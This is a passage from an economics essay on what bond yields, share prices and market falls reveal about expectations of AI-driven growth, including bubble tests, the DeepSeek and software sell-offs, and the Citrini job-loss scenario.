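The economist Robin Brooks argues that bond sales are the wrong thing to look at. Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, uses national accounts data on saving minus investment in each part of the economy:

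households + financial firms + other companies + government = current account balance.

A country borrows from abroad when its households, companies and government together invest more than they save. In the US, the government is the large borrower. Companies outside finance still saved more than they invested in the first quarter of 2026. During the technology boom around 2000, they invested more than they saved, and for a few years their borrowing was as large as the whole current account deficit. Brooks concludes that the government deficit, not the AI boom, is driving up yields.

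His measure has an advantage over bond sales, which can make companies look like large borrowers even when they save more than they invest. Suppose companies keep $100 billion of profits, spend $90 billion on data centres and sell $40 billion of bonds. Their cash rises by $50 billion and their debt by $40 billion, so they have supplied $10 billion of saving to the rest of the economy.

But companies can push up interest rates by saving less, even if they remain net savers. If those companies spent only $50 billion the year before, they supplied $50 billion of saving that year, and the rest of the economy now has $40 billion less to borrow. Brooks bases his conclusion mainly on the level of companies' saving, not on how much it changed. His data also end in March, before most of the rise in yields, and they can't rule out Manoukian's explanation, because investors who expect faster growth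 can sell bonds before companies borrow anything.

Brooks also cites the dollar's sharp fall in August after the US Treasury bought its own long-dated bonds, which he regards as an attempt to hold yields down. The fall fits fear about government debt better than optimism about US growth. It shows that investors were worried about the debt in August, but not how much of the earlier rise in yields was caused by that worry.

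The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) looks at investment instead of saving. Spending on data centres has soared, but total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housebuilding and, to a lesser extent, other construction have weakened. The bank's economists therefore think that AI investment is pushing rates up only moderately. One of them, Cristina Arellano, adds that technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption. In standard models, the natural rate of interest depends on consumption growth, so growth concentrated in technology should raise the natural rate less than broader growth would.

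Flat total investment is weaker evidence against an AI effect on interest rates than it seems, because high rates are one reason that housebuilding is weak. In the extreme case where people save the same amount at any interest rate, extra spending on data centres would raise rates until builders and other firms cut their spending by the same amount, leaving total investment unchanged. The Minneapolis economists attribute high rates mainly to the fight against inflation, which would mean that housing is weak for reasons unrelated to AI. But they acknowledge that data centres may be drawing money and materials away from housing.

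ING's estimate that AI explains a fifth of the rise in long-term yields is plausible, but a tenth or a third would fit the same data. The evidence that AI is not the main cause is stronger than the evidence for any particular share.

### Whether AI calls for higher or lower policy rates

Within the Fed, Barr expects AI to push interest rates up by increasing investment and reducing saving. He had already raised his estimate of the natural rate slightly in 2025 because of higher productivity. He also said that data centres could worsen inflation in the short run if the power grid cannot meet their demand, and concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates".

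Before he became chair, Warsh called AI a "significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Stephen Miran shares this view, in which lower inflation gives the Fed room to cut rates. But in October 2025, while he was a Fed governor, Miran also said AI investment could raise the natural rate, according to investingLive.

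The two arguments are compatible because they concern different parts of the policy rate. A common rule of thumb for an economy at full employment is

policy rate = natural rate + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2%).

With a natural rate of 1% and inflation of 3%, the policy rate should be 4.5%. If AI raises the natural rate to 1.5% but lowers inflation to 2%, the policy rate should fall to 3.5%, as Warsh and Miran would expect. But if inflation had started at 2%, the policy rate would have had to rise from 3% to 3.5%, as Barr would expect. The fall in inflation allows a one-time cut, while a higher natural rate keeps the policy rate higher for as long as it lasts.

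The disagreement is partly about how long the productivity boost will last. Musalem (2026), who heads the St. Louis Fed, explains in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that a temporary gain mainly lowers costs, while a persistent rise in growth also makes people spend more now. The two cases can be compared by assuming that γ, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption, is 1. If AI raises productivity by 2% this year and half of the gain disappears next year, people expect to be worse off next year than this year, and the natural rate falls by about one percentage point. If AI adds one percentage point to growth every year, the natural rate rises by one percentage point. The case for a higher natural rate is therefore strongest if AI raises growth persistently.

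They also disagree about timing. Musalem compares AI to news that an economy will be able to produce more in the future. Investors and firms react by spending now, so demand rises before supply does. If the central bank cuts rates then, it adds to inflation, and if the productivity gains never come, inflation stays high. His staff put the probability that the US was in a period of high productivity growth at 25% in the first quarter of 2026.

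Supporters of lower rates often cite the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan recognised early that computers were raising productivity. But OMFIF's *Jackson Hole 2026* (2026) points out that Greenspan responded by not raising rates. Musalem adds that the Fed kept its policy rate above 5% while inflation fell, which put the real rate above 3%, and that it cut rates in 1998 in response to financial crises abroad.

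Since becoming chair, Warsh has not used AI to justify lower rates. At Jackson Hole, he left open whether and when AI will raise productivity, and said that a Fed task force's work on the subject would have "no bearing" on current decisions. The Fed raised rates a few weeks later. AI was also only part of his earlier case for lower short-term rates. He wanted the Fed to reduce its $6.7 trillion balance sheet and saw this as another reason to cut them, according to Fortune (2026).

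### Whether the rise vindicates the high-rates prediction

Anyone who followed the reasoning of Chow and colleagues in January 2023 and bet on higher real yields has made money so far. An inflation-protected bond with a single payment in 30 years costs about 40% less at the 30-year real yield of December 2026 than at that of late 2022. But the bet would also have made money if deficits had caused the whole rise in yields.

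The 30-year real yield has risen by about 1.7 percentage points since the end of 2022. If investors saw no chance of extinction or extreme abundance then, and growing belief in these outcomes caused the whole rise, the implied probability of one or the other within 30 years would be 40%. ING estimates that AI accounts for a fifth of the recent part of the rise. If the same share applies to the whole rise, the implied probability is about 10%. Even that is too high if much of AI's effect on yields comes from borrowing or from hopes of ordinary productivity gains.

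Current yields are not unusual for a technology boom. The ten-year real yield reached 4% in the dot-com period, according to The News International, but transformative technology, as Chow and colleagues define it, did not follow. Yields also fell around AI releases, which counts against at least the simplest form of the prediction that expecting transformative AI raises yields.

The end of the building boom would provide a better test. Robertson reports that Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, expects real yields to rise until they "choke off the borrowing" that has been driving them. If he is right, yields should fall back once technology firms borrow less. If distant real forward rates stayed high after that, and the government had also reduced its deficit, growth expectations would be a much more likely explanation. If growth expectations were the cause, real yields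 should also be rising in countries with small deficits, and households should be saving less. Event studies would provide more direct evidence if they began to show yields rising when AI progress exceeds expectations.

### Higher rates without the growth

AI can raise a country's interest rates even if that country's economy gains little from it. Investors can move money between countries, so if faster growth raises real rates in the US, European governments have to offer higher rates too. Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that this could cause a fiscal crisis.

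The danger comes from the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. To keep its debt stable relative to GDP, a government needs a primary surplus (before interest payments) of roughly

(interest rate − growth rate) × debt / GDP.

France's debt is about 113% of GDP. With an interest rate of 3% and growth of 2%, both including inflation, it needs a surplus of about 1.1% of GDP. If AI raises both rates by one point, the required surplus does not change. If AI raises only the interest rate, the required surplus doubles to about 2.3%. For Italy, whose debt is about 135% of GDP, each extra point of interest costs 1.3% to 1.4% of GDP a year. The cost builds up gradually, as governments replace maturing bonds with new ones at higher rates.

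To estimate how far rates might rise, Silicon Continent uses a 2025 paper by Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub. In their model, the long-run real interest rate balances the supply of assets, such as government bonds and shares, with the amount of wealth people want to hold. They estimate that slower productivity growth since the 1950s has lowered the US rate by 118 basis points. If AI fully reversed the slowdown, rates should rise by a similar amount. If their own growth did not speed up, France would then need extra savings of about 1.3% of GDP a year and Italy about 1.6%.

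Europe might well miss out on the growth. Strict employment protection made it costly for European firms to reorganise around computers and the internet, and the newsletter Silicon Continent expects the same problem with AI. AI might also raise inequality and so increase saving, which would hold rates down everywhere. Silicon Continent considers this effect minor, but in Maresca's model, where workers cannot own capital, a similar increase in saving pushes safe rates close to zero.

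The rise in European real yields in 2026 fits this account, but Europe's own borrowing for defence and infrastructure would have raised them anyway. If investors specifically feared high rates without growth, they should demand a larger premium for lending to France and Italy than to less indebted countries.

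## What share prices imply about AI-driven growth

Bond yields suggest that investors expect AI to speed up growth modestly at most. Share prices can give a very different impression, because AI firms can become more valuable without the economy growing faster. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, and those of the chip designer Broadcom from about $47 in November 2022 to $325 in October 2025. Faster growth also does not necessarily raise the share market as a whole.

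### Why faster growth need not raise share prices

Suppose a share pays a dividend of D next year, the dividend then grows at a rate g every year, and investors require a return of r. The share is worth the sum of its discounted dividends:

price = D / (1 + r) + D(1 + g) / (1 + r)² + D(1 + g)² / (1 + r)³ + … = D / (r − g).

The price-dividend ratio is therefore 1 / (r − g), provided r is larger than g. The required return r is the safe interest rate plus the equity premium.

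With a safe rate of 2%, a premium of 4% and growth of 2%, the ratio is 1 / (0.06 − 0.02) = 25. Now let growth rise to 4%. What happens to the ratio depends on how far the safe rate rises with it:

| Rise in the safe rate per extra point of growth | Required return | Price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 50 |
| Half a point | 7% | 33 |
| One point | 8% | 25 |
| Two points | 10% | 17 |

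In the simplest theory of saving, the number in the first column is γ, which measures how much people dislike uneven consumption. At a value of 1, heavier discounting exactly offsets larger future dividends, so faster expected growth leaves share prices unchanged. At 2, it lowers them. Chow and colleagues' average estimate of 0.53 is close to the value in the second row, where a doubling of the growth rate raises share prices modestly, by about a third.

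Share prices rise less if the faster growth is temporary. If dividends grow by 4% a year for ten years and by 2% after that, and the required return stays at 6%, the price-dividend ratio rises only from 25 to about 29.

A fall in the equity premium from 4% to 3% would also raise the ratio from 25 to 33, even if expected growth did not change. The BIS reports shrinking risk premiums, so part of the rise in share prices may reflect investors' greater willingness to bear risk.

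Share and bond prices are more informative together than separately. The 30-year real yield rose by 1.7 points after 2022. If the price-dividend ratio stayed the same, then expected dividend growth rose by 1.7 points, the equity premium fell by 1.7 points, or smaller changes in both added up to that amount. High share prices are therefore harder to explain now than when real yields were near zero, but the shrinking premium may account for much of the difference.

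### Growth that the share index misses

The g in the formula is growth in the dividends of listed firms, which can differ widely from growth in the economy. For example, listed firms might earn 8 out of a national income of 100. AI then raises national income to 130, but competition passes most of the gain to customers and workers, new firms that are not yet listed earn 5, and the listed firms' profits fall to 7. If the price-dividend ratio stays the same, the share index falls by an eighth while the economy grows by 30%.

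Something like this may have happened when computers spread. The total value of US shares fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for a decade (Jovanovic 2000, *Technology and the Stock Market*). Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, attribute the fall to investors' belief that information technology would displace the old technologies that established firms depended on. Those firms had outdated equipment and training, and employees with an interest in keeping things as they were. The firms that would profit were still private or did not yet exist. Microsoft, for instance, first sold shares to the public in 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, and firms that had been listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

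Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, likewise argue that investors foresaw the new technology in the early 1970s and immediately marked down the shares of old firms. Jovanovic, summarizing their work, cites three pieces of evidence. In 1973 and 1974, shares fell furthest in the sectors that used information technology most. Households saved less, as people do when they expect to be richer. Between 1974 and 1982, the shares of small companies outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four.

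Jovanovic disputes the usual explanation for the crash, the rise in oil prices in 1973, on the grounds that shares in oil-intensive sectors did no worse than others. He adds that an oil shock should hurt current earnings more than distant ones, raising price-earnings ratios. The ratio for the S&P 500 instead fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years.

That is a good argument against oil, but a weaker one for computers. Inflation passed 10% in 1974 and the economy was in recession, so investors may have required a higher return. The decline relative to GDP also began in 1968, four years before Intel developed the chip that, on this account, alerted investors to cheap computing, so they would have had to foresee it. The figures on who supplied the later gains do not depend on why the market crashed. Someone who bought every listed share in 1968 to profit from computers would have missed most of the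 gains.

Today's established firms are better placed, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta build or sell AI themselves. But much of the value still lies outside the stock market. Private investment in US AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to figures cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). Wang and Chen also warn that if the gains from AI go to its customers, its suppliers' shares may be priced too high even if the technology succeeds. Some listed firms are also likely to lose from AI, and investors occasionally reach that conclusion suddenly.

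### How much of the market is AI

In March 2026, Nvidia was worth $4.49 trillion, Apple $3.83 trillion, Alphabet $3.71 trillion and Microsoft $3.02 trillion, according to Sarkar and Wells. Together with Amazon, Meta and Tesla, they make up the "Magnificent Seven", whose combined value was $20.5 trillion, or about two thirds of US GDP. In 1974, the whole US stock market was worth 45% of GDP.

The S&P 500 weights firms by market value, so the seven firms made up roughly a third of it if the index was worth between $55 trillion and $65 trillion in March. That share overstates the role of AI by including Apple, which mostly sells phones, and Tesla, which mostly sells cars, but understates it by leaving out Broadcom ($1.62 trillion) and the memory maker Micron ($0.45 trillion). *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found the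 seven firms produced most of the index's gains in 2023 and 2024.

With weights like these, the index can stay flat even if investors completely change their minds about who will profit from AI. If the seven firms lost 30% of their value and all the others gained 15%, the index would barely move. Prices would shift this way if investors came to believe that the gains from AI would go to the firms that use it. That might be better for the economy as a whole than if the gains went to the seven.

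### Buying AI shares out of fear

People may also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper written mostly by AI agents under the direction of the economist Andrew Chen, models a household that depends partly on wages and invests in listed shares. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI's productivity. This raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). The gains go to founders and early investors, who hold private stakes that the household cannot buy.

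With γ set to 4, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. In the same event, listed AI firms' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Their dividends more than triple, while those of other firms rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household most needs the money, so the household will pay extra for them, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

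The model gives these price-dividend ratios:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares, with extinction risk | Other shares, with extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The last two columns assume that a singularity has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction narrows the price gap because investors value AI shares as insurance against a singularity, and that insurance is worthless if everyone dies.

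Without any chance of a singularity, both ratios would be about 9.5. So precautionary saving also raises the price of ordinary shares, and when the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, it lowers the safe interest rate from about 12.7% to 10.4%. Actual real interest rates are far below 10%, so the useful result is the gap between AI shares and other shares, and the levels in the table should not be taken literally.

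If the household could buy the private stakes, it could insure itself fully and most of the gap would disappear. Government transfers would have a similar effect. Suppose, in Chen's formula, that the household starts with 70% of total consumption, and that the government taxes 30% of AI owners' consumption after a singularity and wastes 15% of the proceeds. The household's consumption then rises by about 10% instead of falling by a quarter, so it no longer needs the insurance. A credible promise to share the gains from AI could therefore lower the price of AI shares without any bad news about AI.

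It is unclear how much of today's share prices this fear explains. Chen notes that the Nasdaq, an index with many technology firms, has gained about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which is in the range the model can produce. However, some of that gain came from faster earnings growth, which would raise prices even without fear. Wealthy people own most shares, and few of them depend on a salary that AI could take away. Growing fear should also have pushed real interest rates down, but they have risen. Fear may well raise AI share prices somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they are high.

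### What a bubble is

The most common charge against AI shares is that they are in a bubble. In everyday use this means that prices have risen a lot. Economists usually mean that a price is higher than the expected cash payments can justify, often because buyers count on selling to someone else at a still higher price. Wang and Chen write it as

price = fundamental value + bubble,

where the fundamental value is the discounted sum of expected payments to shareholders.

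A bubble of this kind has to keep growing. Suppose a share's dividends justify a price of $100, but it sells for $150, and investors require a return of 8%. The extra $50 pays no dividends, so people will hold it only if they expect it to be worth $54 next year. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the bubble bursts and the $50 vanishes, the $50 has to grow to $60 if the bubble survives. Buyers in such a bubble can be rational, since they know it may burst and are paid for the risk. Statisticians can look for signs of the bubble, because a growing part of the price rises faster than dividends do.

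By this definition, high prices alone do not make a bubble, and neither does a later crash. Two models explain why.

### A boom and bust without mistakes

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) models a new technology whose productivity is unknown. Firms try it on a small scale, and investors learn from the results. The whole economy adopts it only if the expected gain justifies the cost of converting and the risk of being wrong.

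Uncertainty about dividend growth can at first raise the price of the new firms' shares. If a share has a required return of 6% and its dividends are certain to grow by 2% a year, its price-dividend ratio is 25. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the ratio is either 17 or 50, which averages 33. Investors do not mind this risk much while the technology is a small part of the economy, because its failure would hardly affect the rest of their wealth.

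As adoption becomes likely, investors require a higher return for holding the shares, because a disappointment would hurt investors everywhere at once if the whole economy is going to depend on the technology. Suppose a firm's dividends are expected to grow by 4%, and the required return rises from 6% to 8% while the dividend rises by half. The price-dividend ratio falls from 50 to 25, and the share price falls by a quarter even though the business has done well.

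Pástor and Veronesi argue that the result looks like a bubble in hindsight partly because historians study the technologies that succeeded, while investors at the time did not know which ones would. Investors in the model never expect prices to fall, and they earn a fair return on average across all the technologies that might have taken off.

The model predicts that before the end of a technological revolution, the new firms' shares will move more strongly with the rest of the market, and prices will become more volatile for old firms as well as new ones. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's sensitivity to the wider market doubled and its volatility tripled, while the volatility of shares on the older exchanges doubled. Pástor and Veronesi find a similar pattern in US railway shares before 1857. These are only two episodes, and volatility tends to rise in any crash, so the evidence does more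 to show that the explanation is possible than that it is right. Because it is possible, a crash in AI shares would not by itself show that investors had been foolish or that AI had failed.

### Optimism that pays for its own fulfilment

In Caballero's model, investors make a mistake that may leave the economy permanently richer. The economy can settle in either of two self-sustaining states, one with little capital and little AI, the other with a lot of both. Between these states, AI does work that people used to do, so machines don't run short of labour and the return on them stays level as more are added. Their owners become richer, save more and accept a lower return. Beyond a certain threshold, it is therefore worth building more machines.

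Rational investors never get the economy across that threshold, because capital is scarce at the start and its returns do not justify the share prices needed to finance so much construction. But if investors temporarily overestimate what AI capital will earn, share prices rise above the cost of building new capacity, so firms build. As capital accumulates, less optimism is needed to sustain investment, and past the threshold investment continues without it.

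The danger is that investors learn too soon. In the model, their excess optimism after t years is

x₀ / (1 + h₀t),

where x₀ is the initial excess return they imagine and h₀ measures how quickly they respond to disappointing results at the start. Suppose they begin by expecting four percentage points too much, and the boom needs at least three points until AI is widely in use. If h₀ is 0.1, they stay optimistic enough for a little over three years. If it is 0.25, they do so for only 16 months. If AI is not in wide use by then, the boom collapses and the economy returns to where it began. If enough has been built, share prices still fall, but the machines remain and wages end up higher. The investors who financed the boom bear the loss.

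Caballero thus treats whether prices are too high and whether growth will follow as separate questions. The price of existing capital relative to the cost of replacing it is the same in both final states, so once the transition is over, an economist could not tell from this measure of share valuations that it had happened, and would have to look at the amount of capital and at wages.

The model shows that such an outcome is possible, but it doesn't show that the US is heading for one. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows where the threshold would be or whether one exists. The capital also has to last through the correction. Buildings and power lines last for decades, but AI chips need replacing much sooner, and firms might not replace them after a crash.

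### Two statistical tests of AI shares

Two studies from 2026 look for bubbles in the way prices move. Both build on a standard test, which asks how today's price depends on the previous one:

price today = constant + δ × previous price + unexplained change.

If δ is 1, the price follows a random walk, and past gains don't help predict the next one. If δ is above 1, the price is what statisticians call explosive, meaning that it rises faster the higher it already is, as it would if a bubble made up a growing share of it.

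Sarkar and Wells point out that when volatility changes over time, the test wrongly classifies turbulent periods as explosive. For 12 large technology and chip firms from 2022 to 2026, a standard version of the test detects explosive prices in 11, while their corrected version detects them in six. The corrected version dates the start of bubbles in Alphabet and Micron to October 2025 and in the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC to September 2025. All three were still under way when the data ended. It also detects a bubble in Nvidia from November 2023 to September 2024, but none in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026.

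The results for individual firms are less certain than the dates suggest. Sarkar and Wells use a lenient threshold, which would falsely flag about one firm in ten, and only Micron's 95% confidence interval for δ lies entirely above 1. The word "bubble" can also mislead, because Nvidia's revenue was growing explosively too, and the end of an explosive phase does not have to mean a fall in price. Nvidia's shares reached $147 two months after its bubble supposedly ended.

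Chen and colleagues studied that last problem by simulating economies without any bubble, in which a new technology temporarily raises dividend growth. At its usual setting, the standard test should report a bubble in 5% of such cases. It reported one in 93% of cases when they applied it to share prices and in 100% when they used price-dividend ratios. This happens because a large profit expected ten years from now becomes more valuable each year as it gets closer. At a required return of 8%, its value grows 8% a year, which is also how fast a bubble has to grow.

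To correct for this, they estimated how the Nasdaq moved with investment in information technology, patents and productivity between 2006 and 2019, and used the result to predict a fair value for 2020 to 2025. The index averaged about 17% below that value and peaked at 4% above it in July 2023. The gap showed no sign of explosive growth in any of the 121 estimation periods they tried. When they did the same for the dot-com years, some explosive growth remained between December 1999 and March 2000, though that finding was sensitive to the choice of period.

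The two studies agree about the index but often disagree about individual firms:

| Shares | Sarkar and Wells | Chen and colleagues, standard test | Chen and colleagues, after adjusting for technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble since October 2025 | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Nvidia | Bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 | Explosive | Not explosive |
| Microsoft | No sustained bubble | Explosive | Not explosive |
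| Tesla | Bubble from June 2020 to March 2021 | Explosive | Explosive |
| Apple | No sustained bubble | Not explosive | Explosive |
| Nasdaq index, since 2020 | No bubble | Not explosive | Not explosive |

Only Tesla fails every test, and its bubble was over before ChatGPT existed.

The finding that the Nasdaq was below its fair value is weaker than it looks, because the estimate of fair value rises with investment in information technology. In the 2006 to 2019 data, 20% more investment goes with a Nasdaq that is almost 50% higher. If over-optimistic investors finance 20% too many data centres, they therefore raise the estimate of fair value too, as happens in Caballero's model. The relationship is also unstable. In the data that Chen and colleagues used for the dot-com years, 20% more investment goes with a Nasdaq that is only 9% higher. They acknowledge that over-investment can raise the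 estimate, and conclude only that no explosive growth is left after the adjustment, not that speculation is absent.

### Why no test can settle the question alone

Nobody can observe fundamental value, so anyone who tests for a bubble has to assume a model of it. Wang and Chen trace the general argument to the economist Eugene Fama. A test of whether prices are right also tests the model used to estimate the right price, so if prices differ from the model's estimates, either the prices or the model may be wrong.

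In the valuation formula, a small change in expected growth can determine whether a share price looks fair or like a bubble. Suppose a share sells for 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 6%. An analyst who expects long-run dividend growth of 2% a year will say that half the price is a bubble, while one who expects 4% will say that the price is fair. No data available today can prove either of them wrong, because they disagree about growth in the distant future. Tests that use only prices don't solve this problem, because they assume that fair value follows a random walk, which is least plausible when a new technology is spreading.

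Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", and that the risk is greatest in private model developers, speculative data-centre projects and software firms with thin profits. They base this on a review of existing evidence and make no new estimates. Their judgement is reasonable but hard to check with price tests, because it mostly concerns firms that are unlisted or make up little of the index.

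It is more useful to work out how fast a firm's payments to shareholders must grow for its share price to be fair. Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ended in April 2026, so its March value was about 14 times its annualised revenue. If half of that revenue eventually reaches shareholders, the price is 27.5 times the yearly payment, and r − g, the required return minus the growth rate of the payments, is about 3.6%. With the 30-year Treasury yield at 4.6%, as it was in February, and a premium of 4%, investors required 8.6% a year. The payments then have to grow by about 5% a year forever, before adjusting for inflation.

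That is about as fast as the US economy grows in dollars when real growth is a little under 3% and inflation a little over 2%. Nvidia could grow at that rate without transformative AI, but it would have to keep its present customers and profit margins indefinitely. Wang and Chen warn that a few large buyers account for much of the demand for AI chips, that some may have ordered twice during shortages, and that several are designing their own chips. If only a quarter of revenue reaches shareholders, the required growth rate rises to 6.8%, which no firm can sustain forever in an economy growing at 5%.

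## Market falls set off by fears of AI competition and job losses

The level of a share price rests on so many assumptions about the distant future that it can support almost any view of AI. Sudden falls are easier to interpret, because investors are usually reacting to something specific, and because other prices move on the same day. News about AI can push shares down for at least four reasons, and each should leave a different pattern:

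| What investors come to believe | Shares | Treasury yields | Corporate spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be cheaper | Suppliers of chips and power fall; firms that use AI rise | Little change | Little change |
| Profits will move between firms | Losers fall and winners rise, so the index moves little | Little change | Wider for the losers |
| Workers will lose income and spend less | Shops and consumer lenders fall furthest | Down, as investors expect rate cuts | Wider for most borrowers |
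| Something bad may happen, but nobody knows what | Nearly all fall | Down | Wider for nearly all borrowers |

Weak demand and general fear are the hardest causes of a market fall to tell apart. But fear tends to fade within days, and it also lowers the share prices of firms that sell little to households.

Yields also help measure how bad the news about companies was. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the duration of the stock market, roughly the average wait for a shareholder's payments, is 10 or 20 years. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in long-term real yields should therefore raise share prices by 1% to 2% if nothing else changes. When share prices and real yields fall together, the news about profits or risk is worse than the fall in share prices alone suggests.

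### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at reasoning. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Broadcom's shares also fell by 17%, and those of the power producer Vistra fell by 28%.

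The S&P 500 fell by only 1.5%. Nvidia made up a little under 7% of the index, so its fall accounts for about 1.1 percentage points of that. More shares in the index rose than fell, including Apple (up 3%) and the software firm Salesforce (up 4%). This fits a belief that AI would be cheaper, which would hurt sellers of computing power and help buyers. The ten-year Treasury yield fell by about nine basis points, so there was probably some general fear as well, but corporate spreads hardly moved.

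Spending on chips can rise even as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of a task falls by 90% and people use AI for more than ten times as many tasks, total spending rises. Investors who sold Nvidia were betting that use would grow by less than that. In 2026, US technology giants were on course to spend more than $700 billion on the AI build-out, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026). Demand for chips did not slump, though nobody knows how much these companies would have spent without DeepSeek.

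### Software shares in early 2026

A year later, investors worried more about the firms that AI might replace. Around the start of February 2026, Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models do legal and other office work. On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, fell about 16%, and shares in many other software companies fell too. Over the next few weeks, the selling spread to insurance brokers, wealth managers and freight brokers.

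The S&P 500 nevertheless stayed near its record, which suggests that investors mostly expected profits to move between firms. Credit markets also suggest this, since shares in fund managers that had lent heavily to software firms fell while spreads across the corporate bond market stayed narrow. The 30-year Treasury yield reached its low for the year in February, which is also consistent with worries about demand but could have many other causes.

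On Sunday 22 February, the research firm CitriniResearch published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an essay that extended the worry about software to the whole economy. Based on an idea by the investor Alap Shah, it takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, when unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak of October 2026. CitriniResearch calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

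The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. American Express, which the essay names as a victim, lost about 7%. IBM lost 13%, but that followed an Anthropic announcement about using Claude to update the old programs that many IBM customers run. Investors were also reacting to new US tariffs. David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, said only that the market "allegedly" responded to the essay and that the timing fits.

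Even if the essay caused the whole fall, few investors can have believed it. Raising the probability of a 38% loss by less than three percentage points would be enough to lower prices by 1%. The ten-year yield drops by 1.1 percentage points in the scenario, so the same change in beliefs would have lowered it by about three basis points, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

### The Citrini argument

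The core of the scenario is a cycle with five steps:

1. AI agents learn to do much office work for far less than a salary. One that costs $200 a month can do the work of a product manager who earned $180,000 a year.
2. Firms replace staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. A typical firm cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million.
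3. The displaced workers can't find similar jobs, because AI also gets better at the tasks they would move to. They take worse-paid work and push down wages there. A former product manager ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.
4. Spending falls. CitriniResearch puts white-collar workers at half of US employment and about three quarters of discretionary consumer spending. It estimates that 2% fewer white-collar jobs would cut such spending by 3% to 4%.
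5. Firms with weaker sales protect their profits by replacing more staff, and the cycle starts again.

Debt then makes things worse. Software firms default on loans that life insurers helped to finance, and lenders begin to doubt whether the $13 trillion of US mortgages will be repaid, because borrowers no longer earn the salaries they had when they took out the loans. Tax revenue falls because most of it comes from wages, just as more people need help.

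The scenario also includes a forecast that the ten-year bond yield will start to fall from 4.3% late in 2026 and reach 3.2% within four months, as investors see that consumers will spend less. The actual yield on 3 December 2026 was 5.07%.

### Where the lost wages go

Halperin was not convinced, because "the income has to go somewhere". In the second step, the firm's workers lose $30 million. AI suppliers receive $15 million of that, and the other $15 million becomes profit, or goes to customers if competition forces the firm to lower its prices. Total income stays the same, so total spending falls only if the recipients spend less of the money than the workers did.

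AI suppliers can spend the money on data centres, and Halperin mentions a Meta bond issue of around $27 billion as a sign of how much they want to invest. In the scenario itself, technology firms still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres while consumers cut back. Shareholders and the staff of AI firms also spend some of the money they receive, though probably a smaller share than the workers did.

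Beckworth draws on the economist George Selgin, who argues that productivity gains can also reach everyone through falling prices if the central bank keeps incomes in dollars steady. A customer who pays less for software has more left to spend at restaurants. But lower prices do little for a worker whose own income has collapsed, and falling prices make a mortgage harder to repay.

Central banks could fill any remaining gap by cutting interest rates, and governments could do so by taxing the winners and sending money to the losers. Beckworth expects public unrest to force Congress to act. Halperin hopes that very fast growth would leave plenty to share, but says he has no clear picture of how to share it and that economists have done surprisingly little work on the question. CitriniResearch assumes that politicians would act too late.

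The trading firm Citadel Securities also published a rebuttal, by Frank Flight. It relied on real-time economic data, according to Fortune (2026). Such data can confirm CitriniResearch's own statement that the cycle had not begun by February 2026, but they can't rule out a start in 2027.

The weakest part of the scenario is its claim that the cycle has "no natural brake". Suppose workers spend 95 cents of each dollar they earn, and whoever receives their lost wages spends or invests 50 cents of each dollar. Each dollar of lost pay then lowers total spending by 45 cents. If firms cut pay by another 60 cents for every dollar of sales they lose, an initial pay cut of $100 would lead to a further cut of $27, then one of about $7, and so on, for a total of about $137. The feedback would make the slump about a third deeper and then die out. It would grow without limit only if firms cut pay by more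 than $2.22 for each dollar of lost sales.

Firms might even stop automating when they expect fewer customers, as they do in the BIS's demand-bottleneck simulation. The decline could still last for years if AI kept improving and caused new layoffs each year, but the speed of AI progress would then be driving the decline, and the feedback would add to the damage.

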